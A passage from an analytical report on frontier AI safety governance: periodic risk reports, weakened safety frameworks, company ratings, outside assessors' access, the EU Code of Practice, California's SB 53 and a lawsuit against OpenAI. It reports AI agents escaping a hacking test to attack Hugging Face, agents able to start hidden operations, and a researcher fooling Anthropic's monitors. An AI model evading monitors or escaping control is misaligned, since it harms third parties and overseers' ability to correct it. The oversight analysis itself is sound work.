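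The timing of the decision is a harder problem to fix. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes a safety case as support for a decision on whether to go ahead. If someone refuses approval, the project stops. A periodic report mostly describes models that are already running. If its approvers are unconvinced, they can ask for a better report, but the models keep running unless someone separately decides to stop them. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly when it raised its misalignment rating in August.

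thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle, and objects that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on in making important decisions. A more rigid rule has costs too, especially if it stops safe work. But flexibility favours whatever is already happening, because continuing takes no decision and stopping does.

OpenAI's vetoes give reviewers a chance to stop each frontier RL run, though reviewers who approve every run for a year may come to treat approval as normal. A developer that issues periodic reports could create a similar chance by letting permission to use its models expire. If the responsible officers had not approved a new report by the due date, staff would have to pause their use of the models it should have covered.

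### Rules the developer can rewrite

A standing framework binds a developer only until the next version. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The newer versions also added 173 commitments, which Zhu counted separately. Including them lowers the share to just under half.

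Where a developer had published an account of a revision to its safety framework, Zhu found that 64% of the material changes could not be properly identified from it. The figure was 30% on a more lenient standard, which required only a general mention of the kind of commitment that changed. On the strict standard, the accounts failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. These figures depend on some fine judgements. Claude models did much of the classification and only Zhu checked it by hand, though repeated runs and other models gave broadly similar results.

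Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 was the largest revision in the study, with 86 material changes. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. It explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral promises, but didn't mention some other changes, such as dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

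Google DeepMind changed the baseline in its threshold for AI research. The threshold had referred to progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, with a doubling as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". The 2020–2024 baseline was fixed, but "historical rates" could come to include years in which AI had already accelerated the research. The threshold would then rise gradually, like the risk in the invented example.

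Project-by-project review does not protect against this loosening. Reviewers without written rules can lower their standard from one model to the next and leave no text to compare. With a standing framework, someone who reads both versions can at least see the loosening, and the developer can make that easy by publishing a marked-up copy. Anthropic published one for version 3.1 of its framework but not for version 3.0. The marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two of them unidentified on the strict standard.

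### What a standing assessment can cover

Reynolds wants developers to say in advance which changes to a product would invalidate a result. Applied to a training run, this means the developer can rely on the standing assessment for features within the range it covered, but needs fresh judgement for features outside it.

| Feature of the run | The standing assessment is enough if | Staff need to judge afresh if |
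|---|---|---|
| Data and tasks | They are of a kind the developer has assessed | The run adds a dangerous subject or teaches a new kind of task |
| Size | Growth stays within the allowance in the last full assessment | A forecast or an early snapshot exceeds it |
| Tools and access | The model has the same tools and permissions | It gains a new tool, network link or permission |
| Scale of use | Tests covered as many agents and tasks as long | Many more agents will work together, or for much longer |
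| Infrastructure | The same barriers protect the run and nobody has found a flaw | The run moves, or an incident casts doubt on a barrier |
| The model's behaviour | Never | Always, through tests and monitoring of the current model |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Never, though the developer can fix the limit and the decision-maker beforehand | Always |

A run that repeats an earlier recipe on the same systems could therefore need little more than new tests and a short decision. However, a developer that checks the rows one at a time could miss the combined effect of several changes. A new model might be slightly more capable than the last, work on slightly longer tasks and share them with slightly more agents, with each change inside its own limit. If no test combined all three, the developer has no evidence about the run it is planning, and someone has to judge the combination.

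## Do developers keep to their frameworks, and can outsiders tell?

A developer can write a sound framework and then fail to follow it, and outsiders rarely see enough to tell whether this has happened. Most public ratings grade what AI companies publish. Evidence of what staff do comes mainly from the companies' own admissions and from a few researchers whom the companies have given inside access.

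### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from safety frameworks to whistleblowing. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert could decide how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

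| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Has published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | D- | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have never published safety frameworks, but reviewers still graded them D- in that category, giving them some credit for signing general commitments and having safety teams. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A company could therefore raise its framework grade by writing better rules, even if its staff ignored them.

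SaferAI's ratings have the same limitation. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if the company did not mention a principle to 100% for exemplary practice. Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in October 2024, but Meta had overtaken it by July 2025. Google DeepMind replied that the report did not take all its safety work into account. This is a fair objection to any rating of documents, but such a rating also can't show whether companies do the work they promise. The two ratings are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks.

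The institute's grades for risk assessment are closer to a measure of conduct, because they cover tests that companies have carried out. A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people to cause harm, and none of the nine companies had run one on the flagship model under review. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use, which left that period largely unassessed. No other company disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so readers can't assume that the others did any better.

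### Promises missed or withdrawn

Sixteen companies promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (called Zhipu AI in 2024), still had none when the institute collected its evidence two years later. Reviewers described Z.ai as deferring to government guidance instead. Outsiders can easily establish this failure because the companies promised a public document.

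Most promises are harder to judge. In 2023, Anthropic promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, because a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise also covered tests to warn that a model was approaching the threshold, and the current policy did not include those.

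Anthropic's reply is reasonable but incomplete. The company appears to have followed the version in force, and it had made the change seven months before the release. But the old promise required Anthropic to prepare for the next level before training models at the current one, and Anthropic withdrew it while that work was unfinished. The withdrawal was not listed in the main version history, and readers could find it only in a marked-up copy linked from the same page.

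OpenAI pledged to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, claimed that it had not kept the pledge. Sam Altman then reaffirmed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. His reaffirmation does not show whether OpenAI had kept the pledge, and outsiders would need the company's records of computer use to find out.

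The break-in at Hugging Face has raised similar questions about OpenAI's promises to public officials. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition letter, argues that the decisions leading up to the attack were the kind covered by safety commitments that state attorneys general had secured from the company. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counts the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which people who rate companies cannot do.

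Some changes to early promises are defensible. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, written before he led Anthropic's rewrite, Karnofsky (2024) compared early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. He suggested that critics should focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list and eventually settle the open questions. That seems a sensible standard for a young field, but Anthropic met this standard poorly with its ASL-4 promise. The company identified an open question, set a deadline for answering it, and then dropped the deadline with the question only partly answered.

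### Did staff follow the rules, and were the rules good enough?

These disputes mix up two things an outsider might want to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) defines a *compliance review* as an outside assessment of whether a company follows its own framework. An *adequacy review* examines whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks, so a company can pass one review and fail the other.

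OpenAI might well have passed a compliance review just before the July break-in, because version 2 of its Preparedness Framework barely covered the experiment in which it happened. An adequacy review could have identified the gap. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February Risk Report was also about adequacy, because it concerned the strength of the evidence. By contrast, when Anthropic failed to run biological-weapons filters on contractors' chats, it failed to apply a safeguard it already had.

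How much a compliance review finds depends on what the reviewers see. Homewood and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence: documents about how a company governs itself, records of how it implements its policies, interviews and other evidence of how procedures work in practice, and technical evidence such as code and monitoring systems. In the case of the missing filters, policy documents and interviews would probably have shown only that Anthropic used filters, so a reviewer would have needed technical evidence.

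Vague commitments are hard to check, even for a reviewer with full access. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that it "may also solicit" outside expert advice before certain final decisions. The company complies with that clause whether or not it asks anyone. Homewood and colleagues propose replacing such clauses with stated conditions under which the company must consult an expert. They also suggest that reviewers list commitments too vague to check. If companies published those lists, outsiders could see how much of a favourable verdict came from rules the company could not have broken.

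Choosing a reviewer also involves a trade-off. The large accounting firms have long experience of audits and of handling secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research know the models, but as of 2025 they had never carried out a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the two work together on a yearly review, and that the developer delay certain actions until it complies in key areas. At Anthropic's recent rate of about one release every four weeks, a yearly review would cover some 13 releases. It could check procedures that apply to every model, but it would come too late to stop most individual releases.

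Reviewers can also be wrong or compromised. An audit firm that depends on a large client has a reason to be lenient, especially if it sells the client other services. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or have signed confidentiality agreements. However, Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that staff sometimes tell auditors about problems they have not reported to senior management.

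Giving reviewers access also creates a security risk. One study cited by Homewood and colleagues counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Such incidents show why a developer might restrict what reviewers can copy or take away, but they are not a good reason to keep reviewers out.

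Reviewers can be much more confident that a developer followed its testing procedures than that its risk assessment is correct. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between assessors who check how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions, and assessors who apply independent methods. Independent methods can reveal dangers that the developer's tests could not detect, but they share the general limits of AI testing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says the results become less accurate as testers move from single models to larger systems and groups of agents.

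### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most earlier assessments had examined a single model around its release. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they monitored the models and how their staff used them.

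METR asked whether the agents could do serious harm, whether they would try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It tested their abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. To assess their behaviour, it examined incidents from public reports, its own tests and private disclosures by the companies. The main finding of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that agents could plausibly have started a small operation without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or resisted a determined effort to shut it down.

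METR considers periodic assessment of a company much more promising for judging the risk of misalignment than assessment of one model at its public release. It says the breadth and depth of its company assessment let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. The argument is strong for risks that depend on the company's own systems. For example, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. Had the monitors also covered the researcher's notes and planning, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR could hardly have learned either fact by questioning a finished model.

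The companies took part in METR's exercise voluntarily. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from secureainow, reports that they had no right to approve the final public report but could redact the appendices about themselves. They could also withdraw without any public record that they had taken part. The option to withdraw makes it easier to persuade a nervous company to join, but it could distort the results. If six companies began such an exercise and the two with the worst findings withdrew, readers would see four fairly reassuring assessments and never learn about the other two. There is no evidence that any company withdrew from METR's exercise, but a withdrawal would have left no public record.

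METR had less freedom a month later when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post because METR had received sensitive information (METR, 2026). OpenAI let METR query the model, including a version without the usual safety restrictions, and updated some of its answers to the questionnaire from the company-wide exercise. Those answers may be one of the more useful by-products of periodic assessment, since they give testers of a new model information about the company that would otherwise take months to collect.

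### The assessors inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed how little outsiders can do in a short visit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

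On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, matching a promise by Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. thezvi quotes the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions |
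| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Sets its own priorities within an agreed scope; can sample snapshots, training records and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor training and correct faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

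OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of monitoring. METR reported in October that, in an earlier test, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, that would cover how test results affect release decisions.

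Apollo has fairly strong rights to publish its findings. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that staff had switched off a monitor for a week. If the logs were incomplete and OpenAI declined to confirm the account, Apollo could not publish it, but could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm information and explain how this limited its conclusions.

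Critics say these arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what outsiders can examine. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

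Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of an interview with NPR, reports OpenAI's response. A spokesperson said the industry had no established standards for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors could also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

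A lack of standards may explain why the four agreements differ, but not why OpenAI offers less access than its chief executive promised. In October, METR had already said that an outside investigator would ideally have roughly the same access as an employee studying the same question, including access to training code. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. It is still a real improvement on six days of visits, and METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed scope.

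thezvi points out that none of the four assessments under these agreements directly checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce comes closest, because it can read some safety case documents. OpenAI could ask an assessor to check whether each of ten RL runs had a written safety case and a dissent before it continued, and whether the people with a veto had approved it. This would require no new science and much less access than a study of the model's alignment.

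Even assessors with wide access would need staff to feel free to talk to them. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the METR investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during outside safety work. All three now criticise the terms for assessors. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may hesitate to tell an assessor anything that OpenAI has not clearly allowed.

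### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic has come closer to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

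Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

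Anthropic gives METR better terms than OpenAI gives its assessors, but six people can't examine everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. This suggests that METR should examine a few questions thoroughly and say which parts of Anthropic it did not look at.

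Since the announcement, METR has published its reviews of two sections of the August report. The review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October, and the review of the automated research section on 5 November, 83 days after Anthropic published the report. METR took about 73 days to review the automated research section of the February report, so on this evidence outside review is not getting faster. By early November, METR had not published a broader assessment of whether Anthropic follows its own procedures. It may need more time, since its staff had been in place for only a few weeks.

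Much of this work depends on METR. It reviews Anthropic's reports, studies OpenAI's training, tests new models before release and assesses companies as a whole. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that by August 2026 METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers. If METR tends to overlook a problem, it may overlook it at every company it examines. Although METR is a nonprofit supported by donors, it also needs the companies' permission to continue, which it could lose by being too critical.

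Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, which rules out holding its shares or receiving its funding. This removes a financial conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had offered to pay outside testers, which its reviewers considered a constraint on the testers' independence.

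### Robinson's criticism of safety culture

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches, resigned from the company in autumn 2026. In the passages of his resignation essay that thezvi quotes, he argues that specific rules and new laws will not make AI companies careful enough unless their culture changes too, but he does not accuse OpenAI of breaking a particular rule.

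Robinson wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. In three and a half years at OpenAI, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". He said safety practices that worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Achiam's agreement is some evidence for the criticism, because OpenAI employees have little to gain from conceding it.

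A compliance review could easily miss a weak safety culture. If a framework requires a senior manager to approve a training run, a reviewer can check that the manager signed before the run continued. The reviewer would find it harder to establish whether the manager understood the risks or felt free to refuse. Private interviews with people who worked on the run would help, provided the company had not chosen the interviewees. Reviewers could also look at how often managers had sent back a safety case or delayed a run, and what happened to the staff who raised objections.

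Robinson also demands that, before companies build significantly more capable systems, they find a way to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. He thinks this requires new science, because more money and effort on existing methods will not produce the missing knowledge. An outside adequacy review cannot provide that assurance, because the reviewers don't know how to obtain it either.

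## How do existing laws rely on developers' own frameworks?

Outside assessors such as METR need an AI company's permission to assess it. Regulators have legal powers, but under the laws passed so far they still rely mainly on the company's own safety framework and its reports on how it has applied it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all taken this approach. The US federal government has only agreed on voluntary commitments with developers and published advice.

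The authorities' powers over a training run vary widely. New York and Illinois broadly follow California, so the table gives only California's law.

| Arrangement | What the authority receives | What it can test | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Early notice of very large models, the developer's full framework, and a report on each model by its release | The model itself, if necessary with access to source code | Not expressly, though it can keep a finished model off the EU market |
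| California's SB 53 | The published framework, release reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of some incidents | Nothing | No, but the attorney general can seek fines |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Whatever the court makes OpenAI disclose | The evidence, with the help of experts | Possibly, if a judge grants an injunction |
| White House Accord | Nothing it can demand | Nothing | No |
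| Federal practices of October 2026 | Notice of incidents, if the company chooses to give it | Nothing | No, the company's own leaders decide |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of harm large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company must assess and reduce the risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show the European Commission that it meets the same duties another way.

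A company that signs the Code writes one framework for all its covered models. In it, the company divides each risk into tiers, describes the safeguards each tier requires, and explains how it will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This estimate is close to the forecast METR wanted developers to make before training, but it concerns the company's general progress rather than a particular run.

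The company chooses the tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the Code, shows how demanding those tiers could be. A model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The developer must have strong protection against theft before it develops such a model. If a model can complete a full day's machine-learning project half the time, the developer needs a safety case before internal use, and both a governance board and an outside organisation must approve it. The Code doesn't specify any of these tiers, and METR notes that companies can choose others and that the safeguards in its example may not be enough.

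Under the Code, assessment begins well before release. The developer must run light tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points throughout the model's life. It chooses and must justify these points, which might be dates, amounts of compute, stages of development or the addition of new tools. The developer may continue development only if it judges the risk acceptable. But its first full assessment is due only before it releases the model in the EU, so a long RL run could pass every trigger point with only light tests.

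By the release date, the developer must also send a report on the individual model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the developer must explain why it considers the risk acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. If the conclusion is later undermined, the developer must reassess the model and update the report.

For its most capable models, the developer must send an update at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. The developer can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access have not changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similar to one already assessed. A company that releases models as often as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026 could use the second exception repeatedly. The newer model would get its own report, but the older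 one might stay in use for a long time without an update.

### When one model can rely on another's assessment

The Code's third exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer judges this separately for each systemic risk, so a new model might qualify for the exception on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks. Appendix 2 of the Code sets conditions for both models.

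The old model, which the Code calls a *safe reference model*, must either have been on the market already when the Code came out or have passed the full assessment, with its report received by the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the old model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to doubt that the risk is acceptable. The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models.

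The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On relevant, up-to-date benchmarks that are quick to run, the new model never scores higher than the old one, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a small gain in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
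- No known difference in the models' architecture, abilities, tendencies, access or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk, and there is no other good reason to think it has increased.

A developer whose model qualifies must still do a risk assessment and write a report, but can skip outside evaluation before release, free access for outside researchers afterwards, and the six-monthly updates.

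Suppose a developer fully assesses a large model in June and releases a smaller, cheaper version in August. The smaller model scores lower on every relevant benchmark and has the same tools and filters, so it should qualify. If the developer also lets it control a user's computer, it may no longer qualify where the risk is cyberattacks or loss of control, even with the same low scores.

The rule offers little to a developer training its most capable model yet, since that model should beat the old one on the benchmarks. Small gains could still accumulate over several models, because the Code does not seem to prevent a developer from using a model that qualified as similar as the reference for the next one, provided it has completed its own assessment. If a developer treated a 2% gain as negligible each time, the tenth successor would score about 22% higher than the original (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22).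 The requirement to look for any other sign of greater risk should catch this, but only if staff compare the latest model with the first.

If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the Code gives the developer six months to find another suitable reference or to apply the full requirements to the models that relied on the unsafe one. That is a long time to keep using a model after the main argument for its safety has failed.

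### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on developers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if the documents do not show whether a company complies, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of mid-November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or withdrawal order under these powers.

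These powers suit a finished model better than a run in progress. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the compute threshold. Since companies plan their compute in advance, the Commission may learn of a large run before it ends. But the model's report is not due until release, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

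The Commission might argue that a developer broke the Code by continuing to develop a model with unacceptable risks, but the Act gives the Commission no explicit power to halt training. A developer that never releases a model in the EU may not have to report on it to the AI Office, even if the developer's staff use the model heavily. Anthropic's Model 2 could be an example.

### What SB 53 requires in California

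SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in California in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning and RL count towards the total. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds, apply safeguards, protect unreleased weights, use outside assessors and manage the risks of internal use. They must review the framework every year and publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it.

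The company must also follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 therefore makes voluntary promises legally binding, but it sets no minimum for what a company has to promise. A developer that continues training past a certain threshold breaks the law only if it had committed to halting there. Companies therefore have a reason to keep firm promises out of their frameworks, though they must explain publicly when they remove one.

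The first public dispute over this duty came within weeks. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance". An outside group can make such a claim because the framework is public, but under SB 53 only the attorney general can take it to court.

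The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. The office receives the company's own account, and the law gives it no power to test the model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy designed its guide to internal risk reports to suit SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code, since all three cover risks from internal use. It recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. A quarterly schedule alone would be too slow for a model like Mythos Preview, whose six weeks of internal use could have started and ended between two summaries.

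The company must also report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were in a test of hacking ability, not of deception, so lawyers could argue over whether the July attack met this definition.

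### OpenAI's legal version of its policy

While California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law allows something similar only for incident reports, and only if the state designates a federal rule as an adequate substitute. OpenAI instead wrote one document for both California and the EU, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026).

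The new document is the framework that California's SB 53 requires, but in the EU it is a public summary of a fuller document for the AI Office. The Commission may therefore see commitments that California's attorney general and the public cannot.

OpenAI changed some of its internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, when adapting it into a legal document. The legal document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This is close to the definition in SB 53, although the statute also counts serious injuries. The Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an attack that cost $5 billion would meet only the legal document's threshold.

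The cyber tiers are closer to the original, with Tier 2 largely matching High and Tier 3 largely matching Critical. OpenAI also added tiers for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework had mostly left for further research. A model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it can do the work of an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

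The public document does not specify safeguards for each tier. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable. But the document omits a rule in OpenAI's internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, on halting the development of Critical models. If OpenAI broke that rule, the attorney general would have to show that SB 53 covers the internal policy too. OpenAI says the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", which might help the state's argument, but it names only the new, public one as its framework under the law.

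Internal use is another gap. OpenAI applies its risk process to covered models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" to the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but it does not say which cases. The process might cover a model that disabled its own monitor, but probably not an employee who used an unreleased model to design a weapon. SB 53 seems broader because it requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and gives circumvention of oversight as one example. OpenAI's document may not have covered the research model involved in the July attack at all, since the model was being tested and OpenAI did not plan to release it.

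OpenAI's commitment to regular updates is also looser than the Code's. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report, and considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not "materially changed". Under the Code, changes in a model's tendencies and access also count. If OpenAI let an existing model edit its training code, the model's capabilities would stay the same, so OpenAI's exception could apply, though a separate OpenAI rule calls for an update if an integration materially increases the risk.

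### California's lawsuit over the July attack

California sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company on 16 November 2026. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, both older than SB 53, but not SB 53 itself. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so the state could use it to raise a breach of another statute. But Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* do not mention an SB 53 claim.

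In its opening allegations, the state says OpenAI failed "to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It does not name the Preparedness Framework or the Frontier Governance Framework in that passage. The accusation supports a claim of deception, because OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, and the state says it did not.

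OpenAI gives assurances of this kind in its Frontier Governance Framework, which says that its environments are "continuously monitored" and that it runs models in sandboxes with outside connections restricted by default. As described earlier, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI could reply that these sentences are about protecting the model's weights, or that it did restrict the connection and the agents found a flaw. SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

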